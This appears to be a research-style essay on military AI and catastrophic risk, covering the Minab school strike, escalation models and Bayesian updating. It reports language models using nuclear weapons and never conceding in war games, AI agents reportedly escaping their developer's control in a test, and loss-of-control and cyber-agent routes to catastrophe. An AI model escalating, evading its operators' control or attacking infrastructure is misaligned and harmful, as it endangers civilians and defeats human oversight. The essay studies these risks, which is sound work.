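SIPRI puts deaths in armed conflict at 249,000 in 2024 and 238,000 in 2025, using data from ACLED, a project that records political violence. One might expect the total to have risen if military AI were making wars much deadlier. It fell, but only because deaths in Israel and Palestine dropped by 44 per cent, or about 13,000, to 16,933. A ceasefire in October halted the large-scale offensives there. Deaths in the rest of the world rose slightly.

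Deaths in armed conflict don't rise in step with AI use. They rose by 6 per cent in Ukraine, where the evidence for AI-guided weapons is strongest, but by 11 per cent in Sudan and 22 per cent in Nigeria. The number of deaths depends mainly on how many wars there are and how intensely the sides fight. AI could add thousands of deaths in one war, or prevent some by making strikes more accurate, without visibly changing the world total.

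The total number of conflict deaths is also uncertain. Salivio reports that the Global Peace Index counts more than 181,000 in 2025, 57,000 fewer than SIPRI's figure. That gap is five times the change between SIPRI's two yearly totals.

### What would measure military use of AI

Some evidence concerns AI directly. The Pentagon used Maven to sort drone footage in 2017 and to help plan a campaign against thousands of targets in 2026. Its contract with Palantir grew by 165 per cent in a year, to about $1.3 billion by May 2025, but that figure is a spending limit and does not measure how often officers rely on the software. SIPRI notes that diplomats had mostly discussed autonomous weapons until 2023, when they also began discussing AI in targeting and planning, partly because of reports from Gaza and Ukraine.

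The use of AI in war has very probably risen, both in American targeting and in Russian and Ukrainian drones. But nobody outside the armed forces can say whether it doubled or grew tenfold last year. "Routine" use could mean that AI plays a part in 2 per cent of strikes or 60 per cent.

To measure how much AI is used in armed conflict, researchers would need to know for each strike whether AI proposed the target, ranked it, guided the weapon or attacked without a person's approval. Armed forces probably have much of this in their records and could publish yearly totals without revealing particular targets. They could also publish how long officers spent on each suggestion and how many they rejected. The number of rejections would be especially useful for judging how well officers catch errors. If later checks showed that 10 per cent of a system's suggestions were wrong, but officers had rejected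 only 1 per cent, they would have caught at most a tenth of the errors.

Outsiders could measure a smaller part of this use without the armed forces' help by examining drone wreckage. If 40 of 400 recovered drones contained a chip able to recognise targets, the estimated share in similar wreckage would be 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 7 to 13 per cent. Repeating the count every few months would show a trend. The count would still be biased towards drones that crashed without exploding, and finding a chip doesn't prove that the software chose a target on that flight.

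### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The often-quoted figure of at least 175 deaths came from Iranian state media. Officials later put the toll at 168, and in April the local prosecutor reduced it to 156. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The true number is therefore probably a little below 175, but still more than three times California's threshold of 50.

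The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the investigative group Bellingcat concluded from video and satellite images that an American Tomahawk missile hit the area. A US official told the Washington Post in March that the military's initial investigation also pointed to an American strike. Israel has denied any role. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

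The mistake began long before anyone used Maven. The building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but by 2016 it had its own walls and entrances. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that staff cuts had also stopped updates to the lists of places that American forces must not attack.

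News organisations have given different accounts of AI's role. On 11 March the New York Times reported that, according to officials, new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Washington Post reported the same day that Maven had suggested and ranked targets for the campaign. However, a former senior defence official warned against assuming that Maven was to blame, because the site had probably already been on a target list.

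In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found three contributing causes: faulty intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which relayed the findings, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The order for an overwhelming first assault had also left less time to check targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

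These accounts are compatible. People left the wrong entry in the database, and others then relied on software that didn't catch it. But the September account comes from unnamed officials. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. AI very probably had some part in the strike, since Maven handled targets for the whole campaign, but nobody has shown that it proposed this target.

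### Would the strike count as an AI catastrophe?

It depends on the causal test, because the number of deaths is high enough for any of the state laws.

| Test | Does the strike meet it? |
|---|---|
| More than 50 people died | Yes |
| AI directly caused the deaths | No, because people approved the strike and the database error was theirs |
| The strike would not have happened without AI | Unknown |
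| AI materially contributed | Probably, if Bloomberg's account is right |
| California's full definition | Almost certainly not |

The "but-for" test in the third row is hard to apply because AI may have mattered by speeding up target preparation. Suppose American planners struck 1,000 targets on the first day but could have prepared only 300 without AI. If the school was as likely as any other site to be among the 300, there is a 30 per cent chance that it would have been struck that day without AI, and so a 70 per cent chance that the strike depended on AI. If planners could have prepared 600 targets without AI, the chance that the strike depended on it falls to 40 per cent, and the claim fails. If they considered the site important, they would have attacked it early with or without AI.

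Maven could also have contributed to the strike without making an error. An officer without such software might have looked at a recent satellite image and seen the playground. If officers skipped that check because they expected the software to do it, using Maven made the strike more likely. But officers who had to vet hundreds of targets by hand might have skipped the check too. After the attack, Palantir reportedly built tools that look for signs that a target should be disqualified. If such a tool had been in use in February, AI might have prevented the strike on the school.

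California's definition is much narrower. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe this strike was a war crime, so the exemption for lawful federal activity may not apply. But an ordinary missile strike that officers approved doesn't seem to fit any of the kinds of harm the law lists. Someone could argue that the officers' review was too hurried to be meaningful oversight, but they would also have to show that a frontier model such as Claude contributed, and not just Maven's maps and databases.

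A count of AI-enabled harm that covers military users should include the strike and mark AI's contribution as probable but of unknown size. The Pentagon could resolve much of the uncertainty by releasing the target's history, including who or what proposed it, when someone last looked at an image of the site, and how long the final review took.

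## By what routes could military use of AI lead to a catastrophe?

The strike on the school in Minab killed about three times as many people as California's threshold requires, but a death toll in the thousands or millions would take more than one mistaken strike. Military AI could contribute to a disaster of that size through four routes: a war between great powers, the spread of military methods to terrorists, loss of control over an AI system that an army deployed too quickly, and AI hacking agents attacking services such as power and water.

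*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines the first three routes. It covers every kind of war except one between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and fighting with armed groups. Researchers on AI and war have paid these conflicts little attention because a clash between nuclear powers seems so much worse. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether smaller wars could still come within a factor of ten of great-power war as a source of catastrophic risk. They conclude that more small wars would probably make a great-power war more likely and increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. They consider it plausible but speculative that small wars would also increase the expected harm from loss of control over AI.

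These verdicts give the direction of a change but not its size. The paper uses the British intelligence services' scale, on which "highly likely" means a probability of about 80 to 90 per cent. When Kempkey and colleagues call a rise in terrorists' success rate "highly likely", they are giving that probability to a rise of any size. They also don't estimate the risk of a great-power war, so they can't say how much smaller wars matter by comparison. All their verdicts assume that smaller states and armed groups will get hold of capable AI, but the paper doesn't predict when.

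The paper also addresses a slightly different question, which is what more wars would do in a world with advanced AI. Armies could use far more AI without starting any new wars, so the paper's causal steps are more useful here than its conclusions.

### Escalation between great powers

The first of the paper's two escalation models follows individual wars. In words, it is:

Great-power wars per year = smaller wars per year × share that draw in great powers on opposite sides × share of those that escalate towards direct fighting × share in which de-escalation fails

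(The paper labels the result a probability, but a product that starts with a number of wars per year is a yearly frequency.)

Suppose five smaller wars start each year, a fifth of them draw in rival great powers, a tenth of those escalate dangerously, and diplomats defuse 95 per cent of the dangerous cases. That gives 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 great-power wars a year, or one every 200 years. Because diplomats rarely fail in this example, even a small drop in their success rate, from 95 to 90 per cent, would double the frequency of great-power wars.

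AI could cause such a loss in several ways. An autonomous weapon might mistake a great power's ship for a local target. Faster targeting could cut the time leaders have to decide from hours to minutes, and fake videos could make it harder for them to work out what had happened. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute case, because a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels could draw in the United States through its defence treaty with the Philippines.

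The second model describes how smaller wars might worsen relations between great powers in general:

Great-power wars per year = instability multiplier × great-power crises per year × chance that a crisis becomes a war

A multiplier of 1 means that smaller wars have no effect on the risk of war between great powers. If great powers had one serious crisis every two years, each with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a war, the yearly risk would be 0.5 per cent. A multiplier of 1.3 would raise it to 0.65 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the multiplier is above 1 because small wars spread disinformation, let armies test weapons that rivals then rush to match, and lead countries to change patrons. In the Sahel, for example, three military governments expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries.

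The Cold War is the main evidence against this route. The superpowers backed opposite sides in dozens of wars but never fought a war against each other. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but people managed it, sometimes narrowly. They cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. They also cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally. In 41 per cent of those cases, the promise failed to stop the adversary from escalating.

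Neither figure shows how close the superpowers came to war. Operators may have dismissed most of the false alarms easily, and an attack on an ally is not yet a war between great powers. But the absence of a superpower war is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If there were 40 proxy wars and none escalated into one, the risk of escalation could still have been as high as about 7 per cent per war. The record also counts only wars between the superpowers. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years, so if the China of 1950 was a great power, at least one proxy war did become a war between great powers.

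Proxies can also prevent escalation, because a government that acts through them can deny involvement and back down without losing face. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and its confrontation with NATO became much more dangerous only when it invaded openly in 2022. Cheap autonomous drones might therefore lead great powers to fight more wars while making each one less likely to escalate, and the first model doesn't show which effect would be larger.

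Kempkey and colleagues are most confident that wars like Ukraine's speed up the development and spread of military AI. They leave open whether this makes a great-power war more likely. Cheap drones inflict ruinous losses on armoured attacks in Ukraine, and countries have less reason to strike first if defenders have the advantage. Their overall verdict on escalation is "likely", but they think the effect of proxy wars may be small.

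### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in war games. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The scenarios began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

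A newer study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), found nuclear use in almost every game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, over 329 turns in total, as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

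At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, smaller weapons meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. (A summary by King's College London, Payne's university, describes these as threats, but the figure in the paper is for actual use.) In 76 per cent of games, a model threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

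The models never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when they were losing. Deadlines also seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in every game with a deadline and in about one in six without one. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) got very different results by asking single questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers to many variants of each. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time and a nuclear threat 8 to 22 per cent of the time.

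The two results are closer than they look. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns with two players, so each contained roughly 31 choices. If models had an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use at each choice, it would happen in about 47 per cent of such games. Differences between the models or the games could explain the rest of the gap. Only one model, GPT-5.2, was in both studies. Payne also gave one side a risk-tolerant leader, and some players read that their opportunity might not come again.

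This is weak evidence about how states would behave. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and nobody proposes to let a language model decide on a nuclear attack. Real leaders have families in the target area, advisers who can object and armies that may refuse. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several severe crises, so a game in which nearly every crisis turns nuclear is a poor model of real crises. Rivera and colleagues also warn that their prompts probably affected the results.

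The studies are more informative about the advice a model might give. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and not in others. A staff officer who asked only once might take the answer for a considered judgement. The rate of nuclear recommendations also varied with the country the model was advising, from 10 per cent for the United States to 31 per cent for North Korea, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Researchers would have to give human experts the same questions to find out whether the models' advice is worse, and Jensen and colleagues have not yet done so.

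### Nuclear warning and human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. These promises make it less likely that a machine will ever launch missiles by itself, but they don't cover software used to advise a president on whether an attack is under way, what the enemy intends and which responses are available.

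In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to involve only five. Software might have reassured him sooner if it had compared the satellite data with radar, or made him doubt his own judgement if it had been trained to treat the satellite data as reliable.

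Whether an AI check makes nuclear warning safer depends on whether it fails when the sensors do. Suppose the sensors report a false attack once every ten years. If an independent check wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100, leaders will receive a confirmed false warning once every 1,000 years. If the check uses the same faulty data and confirms half the false alarms, they will receive one every 20 years. The second check could increase the danger even though it filters out the other half, because leaders may be more willing to act on a warning that two systems seem to support.

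### The spread of methods to terrorists

Kempkey and colleagues use the same formula for terrorism that Anterola and colleagues use for cyberattacks: attempts × chance of success × severity. They consider three ways war and AI could increase these factors. The table gives their judgements for the future, as AI improves. On the British scale, "likely" means about 55 to 75 per cent and a "realistic possibility" about 40 to 50 per cent.

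| What might change | More attempts | Higher success rate | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and weapons spread from war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps individuals plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

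Only the first row depends mainly on war. A group can download an AI model anywhere, but it learns how to get a drone past jamming by fighting or from someone who has. Fighters bring these skills home, and states pass weapons to the groups they support. Ukraine, for instance, reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to the rebels who overthrew Syria's government in 2024, though this aid seems to have made only a modest difference.

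A method of attack can spread quickly. Cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. In 2025 journalists reported that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. Kempkey and colleagues point out that this can't explain the earlier growth, and that what has spread so far is "human skill, not AI knowledge".

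The cartel figures are therefore good evidence that armed groups adopt cheap drones, but not that military AI has reached them. They also don't show that cartels are getting closer to causing a catastrophe, because hundreds of small attacks may not include one that could kill 50 people. An attack with more drones might be able to. Ukrainian units already use software that lets one operator pick a target while a group of drones coordinates the strike. Skilled pilots take time to train, but anyone who obtains the software can copy it in minutes. Some researchers worry that such groups of drones could one day spread chemical or biological agents.

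But terrorists have rarely lacked instructions. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks, because groups still had to get materials, build a working device and avoid the police. Many groups also depend on local people for money and recruits, and would lose that support if they killed indiscriminately. Several people who carried out or planned attacks in 2025 used AI to prepare, but Kempkey and colleagues found little evidence that it made the attacks much more effective.

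They also cite figures that put 98 per cent of terrorism deaths in countries in conflict. These figures show where terrorists kill most people today, but they are much weaker evidence about a rare attack with thousands of victims, because the attackers might need a quiet place to run a laboratory more than they need to be in a war zone.

### Loss of control under wartime pressure

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators didn't intend and can't reliably override. War could lead to this in four steps. First, an army that fears defeat deploys a system before testing it properly. Second, it gives the system secret intelligence and the power to issue orders and, to save time, requires fewer human approvals. Third, the system turns out to have unintended goals. Fourth, nobody notices or stops it in time, perhaps because inspectors can't enter the war zone, or because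 several AI systems are interacting and nobody can tell which one caused the problem.

There is some evidence for parts of this chain, but no publicly known case combines them. The Minab strike reportedly involved haste and misplaced trust in software, but not loss of control. In the Hugging Face breach, AI agents escaped the control of their developer, OpenAI, but this happened during a company test. If OpenAI's own engineers took days to stop their agents, a headquarters under missile attack would probably do worse.

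A developer's refusal may not prevent risky uses. The American government's decision to replace Anthropic shows that a company that sets limits can lose its place as a supplier, though it doesn't show that the government's other suppliers allow fully autonomous weapons.

However, commanders have their own reasons to be cautious. A weapon that doesn't follow orders endangers the army that owns it, and a failure in battle can do more harm than a delay. Kempkey and colleagues accept that war could therefore make armies less willing to use unpredictable systems. Much military AI is also too narrow for this route. A chip that recognises tanks can cause a strike on the wrong vehicle, but it can't take over a command network. The danger comes mainly from general-purpose agents with wide access, the systems whose military use the public knows least about.

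It is also unclear how much war adds to the risk. AI companies already hurry to release models before their competitors, so dangerous systems might be deployed just as early in peacetime. Kempkey and colleagues list this among their uncertainties and don't give rough numbers for the risk. They conclude only that small wars could increase it and that the question deserves more research.

### Cyber agents against critical infrastructure

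To kill many people, a hacking agent would have to enter the network of a power company, waterworks or hospital, reach the computers that control physical equipment, and disable or damage that equipment. The failure would then have to outlast backups such as hospital generators, which eventually run out of fuel.

The first step is the best documented. Kempkey and colleagues note that AI agents can already find flaws, write code to exploit them and break in with little human help. OpenAI has judged that Astra can do this against many well-protected systems. But no public evidence links AI to a wartime attack on infrastructure.

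Earlier attacks without AI give some idea of the later steps. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power within hours. In 2017, Russian military intelligence released a destructive program, later called NotPetya, through Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world, disabled companies unconnected to the war, and caused losses that the US government estimated at $10 billion.

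The first attack shows how much people can limit the damage when they can still operate the equipment by hand. AI could weaken that protection by increasing the number of simultaneous attacks. If a country had enough engineers to restore five regional grids at once, a human team that disabled three would cause a short blackout. But if copies of an AI agent disabled 50, most regions would have to wait for repairs, and people who depend on electric medical equipment would start to die.

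NotPetya shows that a state can lose control of a cyberweapon even when the weapon makes no decisions. An agent that chooses its own way through a network might stray further from its target. If it entered a rival's military command system by mistake, the rival could take this for the start of an attack. A cyber operation meant only to cut power could then lead to the great-power war described above. Kempkey and colleagues don't model such interactions between routes.

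The best reason to doubt this route is that armies have more reliable ways to destroy a power station. Russia has done far more damage to Ukraine's grid with missiles and drones than with hacking, and replacing a burnt-out transformer takes much longer than restoring a computer. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their systems first. Cyber agents would add the most danger where missiles can't easily reach or where an attacker hopes to avoid blame. Anterola and colleagues estimate one additional very large cyberattack every 380 years, but their estimate is for public access to a model and doesn't cover the agents a state might build for its own use.

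### How military AI could lower the risk

Some military uses of AI could prevent catastrophes. Software that compares satellite images of thousands of sites every day could help inspectors verify an arms-control treaty, or show a nervous government that its neighbour's troops are withdrawing. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to make crises somewhat harder to defuse, but think that AI-enabled communication and early-warning tools could offset or even reverse this if governments adopt them in time. They also mention digital labels that record an image's origin, which would make a faked provocation easier to expose. However, they don't expect such measures to cancel out the damage disinformation does to relations between great powers.

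The same tools can also make a crisis worse. Software that finds missile launchers for a treaty inspector can find them for a bomber crew. A country that relies on hiding its launchers might fire early for fear of losing them. So whether better surveillance calms or frightens a rival depends partly on whether the rival's weapons could survive being found, as submarines at sea probably still could.

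More precise weapons could reduce civilian deaths per strike, and better checks might have saved the school in Minab. But precision lowers total civilian deaths only if armies don't use the time AI saves them to attack many more targets. If AI halves the civilians killed per strike but an army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half.

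## Should rising use in conflict change estimates of catastrophic risk?

AI use in war has very probably risen, and some of that use could make a catastrophe more likely. But how much forecasters should raise their risk estimates depends largely on what they had expected.

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe in the next ten years at 2 per cent (an invented figure), counting only catastrophes that kill at least a million people. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) uses the same minimum for a global catastrophe, but also requires the deaths to be spread across several regions.

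### Updating by odds

The calculation is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 2 per cent is the same as odds of 2 to 98. The forecaster multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the rise in military AI was if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. With a ratio of 1.5:

2/98 × 1.5 = 3/98

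Odds of 3 to 98 are a probability of 3/101, or about 3 per cent.

If armies would have adopted AI just as eagerly in a safe world as in a dangerous one, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 2 per cent, however dramatic the news. The forecaster must also avoid counting the same news twice. Five articles about Maven, the American targeting software, mostly repeat the same evidence. Someone who multiplied the odds by 1.5 after each article would go from 2 per cent to about 13 per cent, despite learning little after the first.

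### The limit on expected evidence

The same update can be written in probabilities:

New estimate = old estimate × (chance of the rise if a catastrophe is coming / overall chance of the rise)

The top of the fraction can't exceed 1, so the estimate can be multiplied by at most 1 divided by the chance the forecaster had already given to the rise. If that chance was 90 per cent, the limit is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and an estimate of 2 per cent can increase to at most 2.2 per cent. With the same starting estimate, a forecaster can use a ratio of 1.5 only if they had thought the rise no more than about 67 per cent likely.

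If use in conflict had not risen, the forecaster should have lowered the estimate, possibly by much more than the rise should increase it. Suppose the forecaster thought a rise was 95 per cent likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 90 per cent likely overall. Seeing the rise would increase the estimate from 2 to 2.1 per cent. If use had not risen, the estimate would have fallen to 1 per cent.

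The growth in military AI use probably surprised few people who followed the subject. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate that the market was worth $6.3 billion in 2020 and a projection that it would nearly double by 2025. But they also expected technical and logistical problems to slow many armies over the next decade, and quoted the political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that most uses would be off the battlefield, in areas such as logistics and training. A reader who accepted all this in 2023 might not have expected software to help plan strikes on thousands of targets in Iran three years later.

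The forecaster can treat that more specific development as separate evidence. If the forecaster had given it a 40 per cent chance, the estimate could rise by a factor of at most 2.5, to 5 per cent. It would rise that far only if a catastrophe were impossible without that development. If the development was 50 per cent likely in a world heading for catastrophe, the estimate would rise only to 2.5 per cent. A surprising event can justify a large update only if it is also connected to the catastrophe.

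### A small update and a large cause

An expected rise in military AI use provides little new information about risk, but it can still be dangerous. It may spread skills to armed groups or shorten the time leaders have to decide.

A forecast that expected the rise should already include this danger. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gave the rise a 90 per cent chance, and put the risk of catastrophe at 2.1 per cent with the rise and 1.1 per cent without it:

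0.9 × 2.1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 2.0 per cent

Once the rise has happened, the estimate moves from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent. If military AI accounts for the whole difference in risk between the cases with and without the rise, the rise adds one percentage point, almost half of the total risk. In that case, a treaty that prevented the rise would have reduced the risk by ten times the size of the update, so the small update is not a reason to oppose limits on military AI.

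Some forecasters may have left military use of AI out of their estimates. They should correct this, and the correction could be large, but they could have made it in 2023 by thinking through the causes. Forecasters also need to check what their estimates already cover. Kempkey and colleagues treat each route from war to catastrophe separately, and warn that the total could be too low if routes reinforce each other, or too high if routes share a driver, above all the spread of capable AI, and analysts count the same danger more than once. A forecaster whose 2 per cent estimate is already based on powerful models spreading everywhere shouldn't add the full effect of their spread through wars.

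### What past wars can show

The number of wars has been rising, but that is little help in estimating the risk of the largest ones. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. SIPRI counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from three the year before. These counts consist mostly of small conflicts, while a few very large wars account for much of the total death toll from war.

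*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. Wars with more than about 7,000 deaths fit a power law, whose exponent implies that roughly three in ten wars that reach a given size in that range will reach ten times that size. In the notation used earlier for AI incidents, *a* is about 0.53, which means a much heavier tail than any in the table of AI incidents.

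Since 1945 there have been few large wars, a pattern historians call the "long peace". Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen such wars began between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, about one every 13 years. To test whether the danger had changed, he kept the dates of all 95 wars and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories, there was a period at least as long and as peaceful as the real one, so a long peace is common even if the danger hasn't changed.

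Clauset (2018) calculated in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* that the postwar peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. The risk of a large war may have fallen, but any fall was too small or too recent to detect in the record. If the risk is constant, the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War is about 43 per cent per century.

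The model has its own limits. Clauset also used it to calculate how long it would take for a war with a billion battle deaths to occur, and got a median of 1,339 years. He told Nautilus, a science magazine, that nobody should treat this as a prediction. If the model had held throughout human history, such a war would probably have happened already, so the rules that govern wars must have changed at some point, though apparently not in the past 200 years.

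Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist who wrote *Only the Dead* (2019), reached a similar conclusion by other methods. He separated how often conflicts start from how far they escalate. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the rate at which states started conflicts fell by more than half at the end of the Cold War, but that he found no trend in escalation. He compared the danger to drawing repeatedly from a pack of 96 cards, in which most cards are small wars and two are world wars.

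Braumoeller's estimate of the years needed is easy to reproduce. Over five centuries, wars involving most of the great powers began in about 2 per cent of years. At that rate, the chance of 70 years without one is 0.98^70, or 24 per cent, which is unremarkable. It takes about 150 years for the chance to fall below 5 per cent. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined, put the probability of a similar stretch of peace at one in a thousand. Braumoeller explained that the results differ because Pinker counted a broader class of great-power wars. These were more frequent in the past, so their absence is more surprising.

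### The case for a decline

Other researchers do see a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, analysed the same set of wars between states but modelled battle deaths in all of them, not just the largest. They found that 1950 was the most likely point at which wars became less deadly, though the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, according to Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine.

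In the fullest reply, *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object to the data that Clauset and Braumoeller used. That dataset includes early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. As a result, it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look far more peaceful than it was. Spagat and colleagues used a newer database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, which includes wars whether or not the fighters belonged to recognised states.

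They calculated how many wars would have begun after 1950 if the earlier rate had continued. The first two rows of the table use their rates, and the last row applies the same calculation to their count of the largest wars.

| Soldiers killed in action | Wars expected, 1951–2011 | Wars that began | Chance of so few if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | 82 | 49 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
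| More than 4,178 (the median) | 40 | 28 | About 3% |
| More than 100,000 | 4 | 4 | No sign of a decline |

This is strong evidence that conventional wars have become less frequent, but not that the largest ones have. Spagat and colleagues point out that their tests could easily miss a real decline in large wars because there are so few. Even for wars above the median size, the tests would have less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent decline.

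The case for a decline is stronger if researchers divide deaths by world population. Clauset objects that this assumes a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Spagat and colleagues reply that absolute and per-capita figures are both useful, as they are for murders. Here, researchers should match the measure to the severity threshold, using absolute deaths if it is a million deaths and the share of world population killed if it is a tenth of humanity.

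Neither database counts civilian deaths, such as those of the children killed in Minab, so neither would show it if military AI made wars deadlier mainly for civilians. The newer one lists roughly 100,000 battle deaths for the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, although historians think tens of millions of people died.

The two sides disagree about the past, but both have too few very large wars in their data to measure a recent change in how often they occur. Suppose military AI doubled the yearly chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War from 1 in 161, Clauset's average, to 2 in 161. The chance of ten years without such a war would fall only from 94 to 88 per cent. Ten years without one would therefore be just 1.06 times as likely if the risk had stayed the same as if it had doubled, and it would take about 177 such years for that ratio to reach 3. For decades, estimates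 of how military AI affects the largest wars will have to rely on evidence about causes rather than counts of wars.

### How far to update

The best argument for a large update is based on how governments have behaved rather than how many drones they fly. The American government barred a supplier that refused to support fully autonomous weapons, and some officers reportedly trusted software to catch errors that it wasn't catching. A forecaster who had expected more caution might use a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise the estimate from 2 to 5.8 per cent. But that ratio implies the forecaster had thought such behaviour at most about 35 per cent likely, which seems low given that armies at war have often rushed new weapons into service.

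A large increase in estimates of catastrophic risk would be much easier to defend if a nuclear-armed state were found to rely on AI, without an independent check, to judge whether an attack was under way. Evidence that a nuclear warning system used some AI would not be enough, since software that checks one sensor against another could prevent false alarms. The case for a large increase would be weaker if inspectors could confirm that independent checks existed.

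Rising use of AI in conflict should change estimates of catastrophic risk only slightly, because the rise was mostly expected and the harm that investigators can connect to it is far below a million deaths. A catastrophe of that size would kill over 6,000 times as many people as the strike on Minab did.

Someone who holds this view should change their mind if autonomous systems escalate a conflict between states. For example, one country's unmanned vessel might fire on another country's ship without an order, and the other side's systems might fire back before either government understood what had happened. Even if diplomats then prevented a war, the exchange would show that several safeguards had failed together.

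**An update on some routes only.** Maas and colleagues support treating the routes to catastrophe separately. They thought autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, partly because making enough of them would be expensive and difficult. They saw a significantly higher potential for catastrophe in combining AI with nuclear weapons, and described six scenarios in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could lead to escalation. Their point about production looks weaker now that Ukraine can reportedly make millions of drones a year, but most of those drones still seem to need a pilot.

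Suppose the 2 per cent consists of 1 percentage point for war between great powers, 0.6 for terrorism and 0.4 for loss of control. If military AI raises only the risk from war by 30 per cent, the total becomes 2.3 per cent. Applying the increase to all three risks would give 2.6 per cent and exaggerate the change.

The transfer of military AI to terrorists would also be a reason to raise the second figure. If a group used copied military software to coordinate a swarm of drones, that would show that AI, as well as human skill, was passing from war zones to armed groups. It would be strong evidence of a higher risk of attacks with more than 50 victims, but much weaker evidence of a higher risk of attacks with a million victims, unless the group could also make and spread a biological weapon.

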